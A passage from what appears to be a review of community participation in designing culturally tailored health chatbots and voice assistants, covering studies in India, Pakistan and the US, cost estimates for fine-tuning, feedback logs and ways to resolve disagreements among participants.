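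A local accent with standard grammar is a promising default for a spoken assistant, since the IBM focus groups and the students in Finch and colleagues' study both liked that combination. But the IBM participants were IT professionals, and the other study had only eight students. The meaning of "local" is also less clear in a district where Black residents live alongside Mexican and Polish families, and any accent the clinic picks will be unlike the one some patients hear in their own community.

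The evidence for **user choice** is clearest for written dialect, where the option to switch was popular in Sandoval and colleagues' survey. User choice allows for differences within a group, and the system doesn't have to guess anyone's race. Its main drawback is the effort of choosing. A patient who picks up an automated call does not want to browse a list of voices, and many people will probably keep whatever they hear first, so the default still matters. The clinic could ask once, during registration, by playing three short samples identified by number instead of by labels such as "African American woman". People who share a phone would need a way to change the setting during a call.

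Choice also depends on what suppliers sell, and a long list of voices is of little use to someone whose accent is not on it. Weinberg and colleagues cite a study of two commercial voice-cloning services in which American and British accents dominated, and people with other accents got lower-quality results.

None of these studies followed older patients as they used a live assistant in their own accent for weeks. Most measured whether people liked a voice, which may have little to do with whether it helps them. Davis and colleagues' recordings would allow a stronger test. Researchers could randomly assign patients to hear one of the three versions, all voiced by the same actor, and compare how much each group remembered a week later and how many went for screening.

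A test with a live assistant should also include the speech recogniser. A familiar accent might encourage callers to relax and stop code-switching. If the recogniser works poorly on their ordinary speech, the assistant would then make more mistakes with a local voice than with a standard one, even though the local voice would have led callers to expect fewer.

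## Choosing content, characters, images and media

A team needs the community's knowledge to decide what the assistant tells people, what character it presents and which pictures it shows. An assistant with a familiar accent can still give advice that its users cannot follow. For example, "Talk it over with your husband" helps some women but endangers others, and a diet plan is useless to someone who cannot afford the food in it.

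### Surface and deep tailoring

Health researchers often divide cultural tailoring into surface structure and deep structure, a distinction that Ken Resnicow and colleagues drew in 1999. Surface structure covers what people can easily see and hear, such as language, pictures, music, food and clothing. Deep structure covers what drives their behaviour, such as duty to family, religious faith, respect for elders and experience of racism. For an assistant, deep structure also includes whose advice people trust and what they can realistically do.

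The Myna Mahila Foundation, a local women's charity in Mumbai, built a reproductive health chatbot for women in a poor migrant community. Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025) studied its design and use in *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*. A newly married woman told the chatbot that she did not want to get pregnant yet but her family was pressuring her to have children, and asked what she should do.

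The chatbot wrote in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in the Roman alphabet, which women had preferred in early tests. Myna's staff also gave it the greeting "Namaste" and replaced the informal word for "you", *tu*, with the respectful *aap*. These changes are surface tailoring, but the woman's question needed deep tailoring. The chatbot listed ways to prevent pregnancy, although she had asked how to deal with her family. A better answer might have suggested how to raise the subject with her husband, which methods she could use discreetly, and where to get them free.

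Surface details such as word choice still affect whether people understand an answer and feel comfortable reading it. A doctor at Myna pointed out that many users would not know the chatbot's formal Hindi term for a doctor, *swaasthya seva pradaata*. She also thought it too explicit to write that a contraceptive sponge "is put" into the vagina, and preferred a word meaning "use".

### Medical accuracy and local norms

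Before the chatbot existed, Myna recruited women through door-to-door surveys and paid them to write questions. The women later tested the chatbot, and Deva and colleagues analysed 2,118 questions and answers from late December 2023 to mid-March 2024. The chatbot translated each question into English and searched documents that Myna had prepared. GPT-4 then wrote an answer in the role of an experienced Indian woman gynaecologist. Finally, the software replaced medical terms with local words from a dictionary that the staff kept updating.

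The women consistently rated the answers highly and never used the comment box. In focus groups they were more critical, and complained about answers that only told them to see a doctor. They had turned to the chatbot because they had nowhere else to ask. Myna responded by offering remote consultations with a doctor, which gave the women something they could act on.

Myna's team regarded medical accuracy as the most critical requirement. For cases where a local custom is involved, Deva and colleagues propose a rule:

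- If the custom is harmless, the chatbot does not question it.
- If the custom is harmful, the chatbot presents the medical evidence without insulting the custom.
- If the custom agrees with medical advice, the chatbot mentions the connection to encourage people to follow the advice.

The Mumbai chatbot handled some difficult cases well. When a user wanted to make sure of having a boy, it answered without scolding her that no method is reliable. When another asked what to do if her religion prohibited surgery, it suggested condoms, pills and other alternatives to sterilisation.

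The chatbot did worse when a user asked whether condoms cause HIV. The reply began with "Yes" and then recommended condoms as protection against HIV, so a hurried reader could have thought it confirmed the myth. Another user asked about family planning for people with no money. The chatbot answered that money did not matter but did not mention free services.

Deva and colleagues did not measure whether women understood the answers or acted on them. The women were also paid testers who did some of the work at Myna's centres, and the research team included Myna staff. The rule is a sensible proposal, but it needs testing with women who use the chatbot on their own.

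Standard tests of medical accuracy can also reflect another country's norms. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, gave Myna's WhatsApp chatbot 330 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores health answers against criteria written by doctors. The chatbot answered 244, and the automated grader gave consistently low scores. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers with relevant training, then investigated why.

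Some of the low scores were unfair. Asked what a contraceptive coil costs, the chatbot gave prices in rupees and explained that government hospitals provide it free, but the criteria required prices in dollars and American insurance rules. When a user's period was two weeks late, the chatbot suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", but the criteria required it to recommend a test explicitly if the user was sexually active. Dey and colleagues prefer the chatbot's vaguer wording because sex before marriage is taboo in India.

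Their defence is less convincing in another case. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and cried every day asked for medicines or home remedies. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The criteria required the names of antidepressants, which Dey and colleagues reasonably think a chatbot should not suggest without a consultation. But she may have had postnatal depression, and suggesting tea as well as a doctor could delay her treatment. Dey and colleagues do not report how many low scores came from cultural bias and how many from real mistakes. A team can use local experts to correct such a test, but it should not assume that every low score is unfair.

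### A doctor, a survivor or no character

Black American women are more likely than White women to have breast cancer diagnosed late and to die of it. A group in Seattle worked with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for breast cancer survivors that serves the Black community, to design a chatbot that encourages Black women to book a mammogram. The organisation's founder, Bridgette Hempstead, chose the chatbot's picture, and a participant in an earlier focus group suggested the name Ebony. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot in *A randomized factorial experiment*.

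Researchers wrote four versions of the opening messages for Ebony, a chatbot. The messages presented her as either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and were either direct or polite. A fifth version, the control, gave facts about breast cancer in Black women without a name, a picture or the word "I". Between August and December 2022, 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 each saw one version, chosen at random. They rated, from 1 to 5, their trust in the chatbot and how likely they were to use it to book a mammogram.

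| Comparison | Difference in trust | Difference in intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor minus control | 0.20 (p = 0.04) | 0.23 (p = 0.09) |
| Survivor minus control | 0.14 (p = 0.07) | −0.02 (p = 0.91) |
| Direct minus polite | −0.03 (p = 0.69) | −0.23 (p = 0.05) |

The polite doctor scored highest, with 3.73 for trust and 3.84 for intention, compared with 3.54 and 3.50 for the control. Each difference is about 0.3 standard deviations (p = 0.04).

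This is weak evidence that the polite doctor works better. Tests of all five versions together found no significant difference in trust (p = 0.29) or intention to use (p = 0.07), and with this many comparisons, one or two p-values can easily fall below 0.05 by chance. Langevin and colleagues write in their discussion that both characters raised intention, as they had predicted, but their results show no significant increase for the doctor and no increase for the survivor.

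The women also watched animations and could not reply to Ebony. They reported what they expected to do, so the experiment cannot show whether any version would lead more women to book a mammogram.

The study also cannot show whether depicting Ebony as Black helped. All four characters were Black women and the control had no character, so the doctor may have scored higher simply because people prefer messages that come from a doctor to messages with no character. A fairer comparison would add a doctor of another race, or one with no picture, who gives the same messages.

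### Why some women felt targeted

Many women welcomed Ebony. One wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features", and a woman who saw the control asked for an African American avatar. Others found the character stereotypical. One pointed out that not all women of colour have natural hair and big hooped earrings. Sixteen women objected to the name Ebony, and 11 of them had seen the doctor. One thought "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan" would have worked as well.

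Both reactions make sense. A Black character shows a Black woman that the designers had her in mind. She may feel recognised if the messages also show some understanding of her life, but otherwise she may wonder why the designers singled her out and suspect that the picture is there to win her over. One woman liked an example of deep tailoring, Ebony's acknowledgement that Black women often struggle to make time for themselves. Another disliked that the chatbot said Black women die more often but did not explain why, since this left the impression of "some flaw in being a Black woman". She wanted it to discuss the environmental, economic and systemic causes.

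Another problem with the survivor character was that she claimed a mammogram had saved her life. One woman objected, "She is just a chatbot", and suggested that a real survivor could introduce herself and explain that she was using a chatbot to deliver her message. This would keep the personal story and make it true, but the real survivor would need to approve the words the chatbot attributes to her.

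Cierra Sisters' involvement did not prevent these objections, but the survey revealed them before the chatbot reached patients. A team that designs a character with a small group should show it to people outside the group and ask them to say what they dislike as well as give it a score.

### Characters that people trust too much

A character can also be too persuasive. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, in August 2024. They showed the workers four mock chatbots that gave the same advice in different ways. For a question about when to give babies the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, the answers began roughly as follows:

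- **Neutral:** The vaccine should be given at birth.
- **Peers:** 84% of health workers in your area give it at birth.
- **Friend:** Radhika, a health worker in your area, said to give it at birth.
- **Health department:** Official guidelines require it at birth.

The workers strongly preferred the friend version. The odds of choosing it over the neutral version were about 7.4 to 1, and they chose it in 90% of direct comparisons with the health department version, which was the least popular.

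The researchers then showed the workers more answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether they would follow each one. One wrong answer was to stop recommending a hospital birth if the family objected, even though the mother wanted one. Wadhwa and colleagues measured "calibrated trust" as the share of correct answers that workers would follow minus the share of wrong answers they would follow. Workers were more likely to accept wrong advice from the friend, and more likely to stop and check when the tone was official. The difference grew when official guidance clashed with local realities.

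The health workers judged single answers on a screen, so patients in a real conversation might behave differently. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about Langevin and colleagues' experiment, which treated more trust as better and never showed the women a wrong answer. A team testing characters should include some wrong answers and tell participants about them afterwards, as the researchers did in Rajasthan. Radhika was fictional, and an assistant in real use should not invent a colleague to make its advice more convincing.

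### How developers adapt content

Developers of working assistants have to adapt much more than a character. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 AI developers and subject experts in June and July 2025 for *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*. The interviewees worked on eight projects in health, farming, education and law across seven countries in Asia, Africa and South America.

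Language limited what some teams could offer. Shiksha Copilot helps Indian teachers to write lesson plans. GPT-4 wrote good plans in English but poor ones in Kannada, a language of southern India, so the developers had it write in English and used an Indian model to translate. VetBot advises farmers about their animals. Its team tried adding local Tamil words, such as different words for fever, to the model's instructions. There were too many words to add, and the team eventually asked farmers to use standard Tamil.

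Other choices depended on users' daily lives. Shiksha Copilot's model illustrated a lesson on nutrition with Caesar salad, which means little to a child in rural India. The team instructed the model to use Indian examples and divided the state of Karnataka into three regions with different food, climate, plants and animals. The assistant now offers teachers examples from each region to choose from. PROMPTS, which answers mothers' questions in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, uses text messages so that women with basic phones can use it without paying for data. VetBot avoids recommending treatments that poor farmers cannot afford.

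The subject determined which sources an assistant could use. The health chatbots and VetBot relied on documents that experts had checked, but the experts also had to catch mistakes in how the software used them. For example, VetBot recommended goat treatments for lambs because the Tamil term for lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for goat, *aadu*. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where the government promotes natural farming, FarmerChat uses only government documents. These are local, but they reflect government policy, and farmers who want advice on chemical pesticides may disagree with that policy.

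Safety rules sometimes overrode what users wanted. ASHABot, an assistant for Indian health workers, refuses to discuss the sex of an unborn baby because Indian law prohibits revealing it. Doctors review every answer from CataractBot before an eye patient sees it, and PROMPTS sends medical questions to human staff. But the teams neglected subtler harms, such as caste bias, because they lacked time and money.

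Dennison and colleagues did not interview any users, and two of the researchers had helped develop three of the assistants, so their study is better evidence of what developers tried than of what communities thought of the results. The study also shows how much work local content takes. Teachers had to review about 800 lesson plans for each of six school grades in every state that used Shiksha Copilot, and repeat the review whenever the curriculum changed.

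### Letting communities judge images

Image generators make mistakes that designers from outside a community may not notice, such as a guide cane for blind people that looks like a wooden walking stick. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues describe a way for communities to write the criteria for judging such images. It has five steps:

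1. **Choose the objects.** Researchers from each community picked two. For blind and partially sighted people in the UK, these were a guide cane and a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille. For people from Tamil Nadu in southern India, they were a board game and a drum, and for people from neighbouring Kerala, a white-and-gold saree and a racing boat.
2. **Discuss examples.** In one-hour online workshops, 27 people considered AI-generated images and real photographs. Blind participants heard descriptions. They discussed whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and why.
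3. **List what matters.** Participants named the features that a good picture needs.
4. **Write a rubric.** Researchers turned these features into a short list of yes-or-no criteria, leaving out any that participants strongly disagreed about.
5. **Score new images.** A researcher who had led the workshops checked 50 new images of each object against the rubric, and GPT-4o did the same. An image had to meet every criterion to pass.

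The rubric for a guide cane requires a long stick with white sections and a tip, and rules out deformed canes, curved handles, wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. Participants thought about how a person would use the object, for example by imagining how to hold the cane. The rubrics GPT-4o wrote lacked this knowledge. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a visual display, which a blind user cannot see.

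Participants also made choices that facts alone could not settle. Braille notetakers can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, so a picture of either is accurate. Blind participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard because it better represents their tactile culture and supports their campaign for accessible technology.

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of images, but this is weak evidence that automated scoring is reliable. Most of the images were bad, so a judge that rejected every one would also have scored well. The last column of the table shows how often that judge would have agreed with the researcher, calculated from the published pass rates.

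| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Board game | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Drum | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Racing boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than this crude judge only on the guide cane. Of the images it passed, the researcher had rejected about three-quarters of the notetakers and every boat. GPT-4o could tell whether a cane was white (98% agreement) but not whether braille dots formed a valid pattern (39%). Newer models may do better, but a team should check them against people's judgements before relying on them. Until then, the team could use a model to discard the obvious failures for some objects and have community members approve or reject the rest.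 This would not have worked for the board game, where GPT-4o rejected most of the good images too.

Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation. They paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees (less than £5) in India. The rubrics cover single objects, and a picture of a family meal or a clinic visit would raise harder questions about who is present and what they are doing.

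### Whose culture and whose norms

Deva and colleagues list 21 things to consider about a culture, from laws and diet to caste and privacy at home. The list is a useful reminder, but they warn that adding facts to a database is not enough, because culture changes and is partly subjective. When a woman asked whether Muslims accept family planning, the Mumbai chatbot included permanent sterilisation among the methods that Islam permits, although many Muslim scholars forbid it except for medical reasons. A better answer would acknowledge the disagreement and describe both temporary and permanent methods, so that she could decide which were acceptable to her.

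The assistant can also ask the user about herself instead of guessing from her religion or neighbourhood. But some users may be unable or unwilling to answer. When the Mumbai chatbot asked one woman about her periods, weight and health to work out why she was not getting pregnant, she replied that she had no information and just wanted to know the possible reasons. An assistant should give a useful general answer first and make personal questions optional.

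A small group can also leave out people within its own community. Johnson and colleagues' participants disagreed about a third of the workshop images, and the researchers dropped the criteria they could not agree on, including one about red tape on a guide cane. In Britain, red bands on a white cane show that its user is deafblind. The criterion against candy-cane stripes could lead a judge to reject an accurate picture of a deafblind person's cane. A team can reduce this risk by recording disagreements and asking the people most affected before settling on a rule.

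Conflicts are hardest when most of a community supports a norm that harms some of its members. *Socheton* (2025) describes focus groups for a reproductive health tool in which participants wanted the content to fit the community's cultural sentiments. Some were unhappy that a health worker had recommended menstrual cups instead of homemade cloth pads. One feared that a girl's family would be unable to marry her off if anyone found out. Participants agreed that cups were good products, provided the family accepted them. But a girl whose family refuses might still want to know about them.

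Some users value an assistant because it contradicts their families. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a user of a menstrual health chatbot in Pakistan said it "negated the things that our families believed". Others described it as a private place to ask questions without judgement. If the developers had let families approve every answer, the chatbot might have lost much of its value to these women.

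Myna designed its chatbot to support women's control over their own health, so the chatbot tells users that family planning is a shared responsibility and that a vasectomy does not make a man less masculine. But Deva and colleagues also recommend that the chatbot encourage users to talk to a community leader as well as a doctor whenever custom and medicine conflict. This could expose a woman who is using contraception in secret. It would be safer to offer her a confidential conversation with a doctor first, and to mention a community leader only if she wants one.

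Community members can still decide a lot, such as which words the assistant uses for a menstrual cup, what examples it gives and whether it raises the subject unprompted, but they should not be able to stop it from giving an accurate answer to a girl who asks.

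## Turning feedback into changes to the system

A community's request takes effect only when someone changes a specific part of the assistant. Before answering, the team has to work out which part that is and who controls it.

### Where a request can take effect

The table describes a small organisation that rents a language model and builds an assistant on top of it. The costs are rough estimates.

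| Part | Who usually controls it | Cost of a change | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface wording and settings | The team | Hours | Watch new users do a task, such as deleting a conversation |
| Instructions to the model | The team | Hours, plus retesting | Ask the same saved questions before and after |
| Reference content | The team and its experts | Days or weeks of experts' time | Ask questions in users' own words and spelling, and have an expert check the answers |
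| Extra training | The team, if the model's owner allows it | A few dollars for computing, thousands for examples and hosting | Have community members compare old and new answers without knowing which is which |
| Voice | The team chooses from a supplier's list | Minutes to switch, weeks to record a new one | Play it to people of the users' age |
| Foundation model | A large company | Days to switch to another, possibly over a billion dollars to train one | Repeat every earlier test |
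| Whether to build | Whoever holds the budget | Little before the contract, a lot afterwards | Compare the assistant with other uses of the money |

*Designing Around Stigma* describes a menstrual health chatbot whose developers held workshops with 30 college students in Lahore, Pakistan. The students relied on cheap data packages that covered WhatsApp but not general browsing, so the developers put the chatbot on WhatsApp. The students skimmed ChatGPT's long replies, so the developers instructed theirs to stay under about 120 words. ChatGPT also gave inconsistent answers about the myth that "filthy" blood stays in the body, and one answer treated it as a possible health problem. The developers had a gynaecologist answer the students' questions and used the answers as reference content.

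Instructions alone could not meet every request. The students wrote Urdu in the Roman alphabet, mixed with English, and the model kept switching language. The developers improved this by adding a small separate program that classified each message as English or Urdu. Seven students then tried the chatbot for a week and complained that it was slow and that they could not tell whether their messages had arrived. The developers reconfigured the server and turned on WhatsApp's read receipts.

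Some problems remained. In a later two-week trial, 13 women asked about eight topics that had not come up in the workshops, including pregnancy and urinary infections, perhaps because these were too intimate for a group. A team therefore needs to keep adding reference content after launch. One woman asked whether her dental medicine was "warm", a traditional property that many Pakistanis attribute to foods and medicines, and the chatbot interpreted the word as temperature. The workshops had also shown that some students shared phones, but the developers added no privacy features beyond WhatsApp's own.

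Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples, and can teach it a style that is hard to describe in instructions. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) reports on a chatbot whose developers fine-tuned an open model, Gemma 3, to be warm and brief. Giving the chatbot reference documents as well did not improve its replies on average, so each addition is worth testing separately.

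Counting complaints is a poor way to test whether a change to the system has worked. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analyses 107 pieces of feedback on software that drafts medical notes. When clinicians complained that it attributed words to the wrong speaker, the developers changed its instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and these complaints became much rarer. Error reports fell from 78.6% of all feedback in September to 30% in December, but that share can also fall because dissatisfied users have stopped writing in. Running the same recorded consultations through the old and new versions would be a better test.

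### Instructions that a community writes itself

An assistant's instructions are in plain language, so a community can control them. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for doing this in online groups. A member proposes a task for the group's chatbot, such as telling people where to post advertisements. A language model then generates messages that might expose a problem with the instructions, such as a vague phrase, a rule that is too narrow or an unwanted effect on the group. Members see how the chatbot would reply and vote on whether each reply is good.

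The tool saves these cases and runs them again whenever someone edits the instructions. This practice, which software engineers call regression testing, helps members notice when a new fix has brought back an old problem. By default, a change needs three votes in favour to go live.

Over five days, six groups on the chat platform Discord put 69 tasks into use. Members said 59% of their edits responded to a specific case and 37% addressed a general issue. One group became hesitant about a "gaslighting" bot after reading its replies. The groups included a band's fans and a student club, for whom a bad answer matters little. A clinic would need a nurse's approval as well as residents' votes, but residents could still judge sample replies without learning to write instructions.

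### The participatory ceiling

None of these methods changes the foundation model. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to give outsiders a say in these models. Companies had paid people to choose the better of two answers, asked experts to look for flaws, and invited the public to vote on rules. Nearly all these efforts reached only the "consult" or "include" modes of participation. One partial exception was a project in which African artists were to build a collection of their work and license it to AI developers.

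Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. A few large companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. Developers also want a foundation model to work for every purpose, whereas people know most about their own circumstances. A teacher can give detailed advice about a tutoring program for her classroom, but she has much less to go on if a company asks whether a model should value respect above clarity.

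A more recent exercise supports much of this argument. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers. Where their rankings conflicted with the company's published rules for its models, researchers drafted changes to the rules. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase, the company clarified a rule on political content but refused to allow more political content tailored to individuals, though many participants had wanted it.

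The public influenced the rules, but OpenAI chose the sample questions, included only people who could read English, and made the final decisions internally without checking its proposals with the participants. The company may have been right to worry about mass political manipulation, but participants had no way to challenge its decision.

Suresh and colleagues propose that communities hold power at two levels above the foundation model. The "surface" is a single product, such as one clinic's assistant, and local people can decide whether to use AI there at all. The "subfloor", between the product and the foundation model, contains data, tests, adapted models and rules that a whole field can share. A charity, union or local government could own it.

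In one hypothetical example, hospitals want software that transcribes medical appointments. Patient organisations collect speech in their communities' dialects and identify risks to check, such as poor care for Black mothers. They pool the recordings to train a shared speech recogniser and test it for all of these risks. Each hospital and its patients then decide whether to use it, without repeating the work. A subfloor could also bargain with the companies that make foundation models. For example, a single journalist would struggle to get paid for the use of their articles, but a journalists' union could demand payment on its members' behalf.

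### What open models and cheap training change

Customising a model has become very cheap since 2024. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and run it on their own computers. In August 2026, the provider Together AI charged $0.48 per million tokens (word fragments) for a light form of training on smaller models, with a $4 minimum, according to the software company HatchWorks. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training a small model on another service.

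If residents wrote 2,000 sample conversations of 500 tokens each, they would produce a million tokens. Training a model on them three times would cost $1.44 at Together AI's rate, so the team would pay the $4 minimum charge.

The other costs are much higher. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* estimates that preparing the data costs $3,000 to $8,000 in labour and that hosting the trained model costs $4,700 a month, or $56,400 a year. Many community organisations could not afford that hosting. Running a small model on the organisation's own computer might cost much less, but somebody would have to maintain it.

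Open models give communities more control because a group can keep using the version it has tested, whereas a supplier can change or withdraw a model the group rents. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Predibase Pricing* (2026) reports that OpenAI began winding down its self-service fine-tuning in May 2026. A group that had relied on it would need another way to adapt its assistant.

However, the group still starts from a model whose training data it did not choose. A few thousand examples can change its tone far more easily than they can correct everything it learned from the internet. Suresh and colleagues argue that this limit applies to open models too, because only organisations with vast resources can build them. Cheap training has made their proposal for shared, adapted models more practical, but it has not given communities a say in how companies build the foundation model.

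### Participation and scale

Commitments to one place are hard to reconcile with a product sold everywhere, as Sloane and colleagues pointed out. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, examine this conflict. Elmqvist and colleagues summarise their argument as three differences:

- Commercial development is centralised, while participation takes place in many separate groups.
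- Companies look for groups they can count, such as women aged 18 to 34 in Pakistan. Communities define themselves, as the tenants of one housing estate might.
- Companies tend to value input for instrumental reasons, whereas participants may value having a say for its own sake.

A representative sample can still leave small groups with little influence. Suresh and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic asked 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a model and kept the rules that had broad support. A group that makes up 1% of adults would have about ten people in such a sample, so it would need many votes from outsiders to get a rule adopted. In *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, Moats (2024) questions the assumptions that participation should produce abstract principles, that people should agree on them and that participants should be representative.

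Local projects run into problems when they grow. *Making Doula Coordination Breakdowns Visible* (2026) describes a platform designed with doulas, who support women during pregnancy and after birth. Its developers do not yet know how to serve several agencies without building a separate version for each or erasing differences in how they work.

One reply is that many local efforts can add up to something large. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project by Nekoto and colleagues that produced translation systems for more than 30 African languages, with contributors who had no formal training. Young and colleagues argue that participation needs its own infrastructure, with investment on the scale that allowed commercial AI to grow. In a separate article, Young calls the tensions "not irresoluble" because affected communities can direct developers to problems that people actually have.

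Shared tests are a modest form of such infrastructure. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), researchers asked civil society organisations what people might ask a health chatbot and what a safe, useful answer would be. For example, ten clinics could share a set of tests based on such interviews, and each could add 20 questions of its own. *The Right to AI* (2025) likewise suggests combining local autonomy with common guidelines.

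Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that shared infrastructure has risks. An organisation that tried to represent all speakers of English could become as remote as a technology company. If a shared model harms a patient, it may be unclear whether the clinic, the organisation that adapted the model or its original developer is responsible. Communities would also have more meetings to attend and data to manage. It makes most sense to share work that is expensive and similar everywhere, such as safety tests, and to leave each community in charge of voices, examples and the decision to launch.

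### A feedback log

In *FeedbackLogs*, Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023) propose that a team keep a written record of what it does with each piece of feedback. The team writes down whom it asked, what it showed them and what they said. It then records the changes it considered, why it chose one and what effect that had. If it decides to do nothing, it gives the reason. Barker and colleagues also advise making one change at a time where possible, so that the team can tell which one worked.

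In one log, a clinician listed questions that a WhatsApp assistant for asthma patients should cover. The developers considered training the model on them but recorded that this gave unstable results, so they made the questions part of the assistant's requirements instead. The entry could save a later developer from repeating the failed approach.

A log is of little use to participants if they never hear what is in it. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without results can cause "participation fatigue". The following example therefore includes a report back to each person. It is entirely invented, including the test results. Residents have tried the imagined clinic's telephone assistant for blood pressure, and the clinic logs five comments:

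1. **"It talks too fast."** The clinic sets a requirement that nine in ten residents can write down a two-step instruction after one hearing. This concerns the voice. The clinic accepts the request and slows the speech by a fifth, and the number who succeed rises from 11 to 18 out of 20. Staff play both speeds at the next meeting.
2. **"It told me to cook from scratch, and I only have a kettle."** Every answer about food must now include something that needs no cooker. The clinic accepts this and asks a dietitian to add to the reference content. The assistant passes on 24 of 25 test questions and fails on one about breakfast. The dietitian fills the gap, all 25 pass, and staff read the new answers to the resident.
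3. **"My grandson answers my phone."** The assistant must reveal nothing about a patient until the caller enters a code. The clinic accepts this and adds it to the model's instructions, but staff posing as relatives still learn the name of a medicine in 3 of 40 calls. The developer then changes the software so that the model cannot open the patient's record without the code. A second round of 40 calls reveals nothing. Staff warn residents that a relative who knows the code can still get in.
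4. **"It should tell me if I can stop my tablets when my numbers are good."** The resident wants a yes or no. The clinic refuses, because stopping some tablets can be dangerous and the assistant cannot examine anyone. It changes the instructions so that the assistant offers a call from a pharmacist the same day. Staff ask the question in 30 ways, and the assistant makes the offer every time without approving the change. The clinic phones the resident to explain the refusal and names a doctor who will hear objections.
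5. **"I'd rather you paid for another nurse."** This concerns whether to build the assistant. The clinic sets a requirement to publish what the same money would buy in nursing hours, and finds that it would pay for a nurse two days a week. It refuses to move the money because the grant covers only technology. But it promises residents that it will close the line after six months if fewer than half of callers get the help they need. That test is still to come.

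After the fourth change, the clinic puts all its saved questions to the assistant again. The assistant now offers a pharmacist to people who ask about opening hours, so the developer narrows the instruction and repeats the tests.

The fifth comment would be the easiest to lose because it doesn't correspond to any part of the software. It also came too late to affect the grant. *The urban right to AI* argues that participation has to cover commissioning and procurement as well as feedback after launch. If residents had seen the grant application, they could have asked the clinic to seek money for a nurse instead.

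### When participants disagree

The log is harder to fill in when residents disagree. Suppose 18 of the clinic's 22 participants want a text message summarising each call, but the other four fear that a relative would read it.

A majority vote is quick and easy to understand, but here it would put the whole risk on the four people who were outvoted. Delgado and colleagues contrast adding up preferences with deliberation, in which people give reasons and may change their minds. The 18 in the majority might give way if they understood the danger. But deliberation takes longer, and the four might have to explain in front of their neighbours why they are afraid of someone at home.

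By default, a change in Botender needs three votes, which would let three keen members decide for a much larger group. Each group can raise this number.

**User choice** lets each person have what they want, but as with voices, it takes effort and still needs a default. A controlling relative could also switch the messages on or demand to know why they are off.

**Prioritising those most at risk** would mean sending no summaries. The majority would lose a convenience, and someone would have to decide whose risk is greatest. A patient who forgets what the assistant said about a medicine could also be seriously harmed.

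**Leaving the feature out** for everyone has the same immediate result, but the team does not have to judge anyone's risk. The team may also stop looking for a safer version. Dropping whatever people disagree about can remove things that matter a great deal to a few people, as happened with the red bands on deafblind people's canes. OpenAI's exercise focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

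A vote is reasonable for something that has to be the same for everyone and is unlikely to harm anyone, such as the assistant's name. If a feature could expose someone to violence, the team should protect that person first and then look for another way to meet the majority's need. The clinic could let patients call back, enter their code and hear the summary again. This would leave no message on the phone, although the clinic's number would still appear in the call history.

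## Checking whether community input changed what was built

The imagined clinic slowed its assistant's speech after a resident complained, and more residents could then write down a two-step instruction. Even a record this good leaves some doubt, because the developers might have slowed the voice anyway, and residents who took the test twice may have improved from having heard the instruction before. To show that participation works, a team needs evidence both that the input changed the assistant and that the change helped.

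### Four grades of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | At the imagined clinic | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The team says that input mattered | The final report thanks residents for shaping the assistant | The team wants to look good, or had already planned the changes |
| A document links a comment to a change | The log records the complaint about speed, then the slower voice | Any tester might have made the same complaint, and the change may not have helped |
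| A measure improved after the change | More residents write down the instruction correctly | Practice, a newer language model, or different people in the second test |
| A version made with the community beat one made without it | The clinic sends callers to one of two versions at random, and the residents' version helps more of them | The residents' version had more time, more money or better developers |

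For example, the developers' evidence that feedback had raised the usability score of the HIV prevention companion in southern Africa was of the weakest kind.

Before-and-after tests are especially unreliable for an assistant that runs on another company's language model. If the supplier releases a better model between the two tests, the answers may improve even if the residents' input made no difference. The team can separate the two effects by also running the old instructions on the new model.

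Comparing the assistant directly with a version built without community input avoids most of these problems, but the team has to spend money on a second version that could have gone into improving the first. A clinic that has promised residents a say may also be reluctant to build one without their input.

A trial also cannot answer every question. For people who value participation for its own sake, a record of residents vetoing a feature is better evidence than a rise in the number of satisfied callers.

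### What participants could change in research projects

Input can only change the parts of a system that the team is willing to discuss. Delgado and colleagues checked what participants could influence in each of the 80 research projects they reviewed in 2023:

| What participants could influence | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
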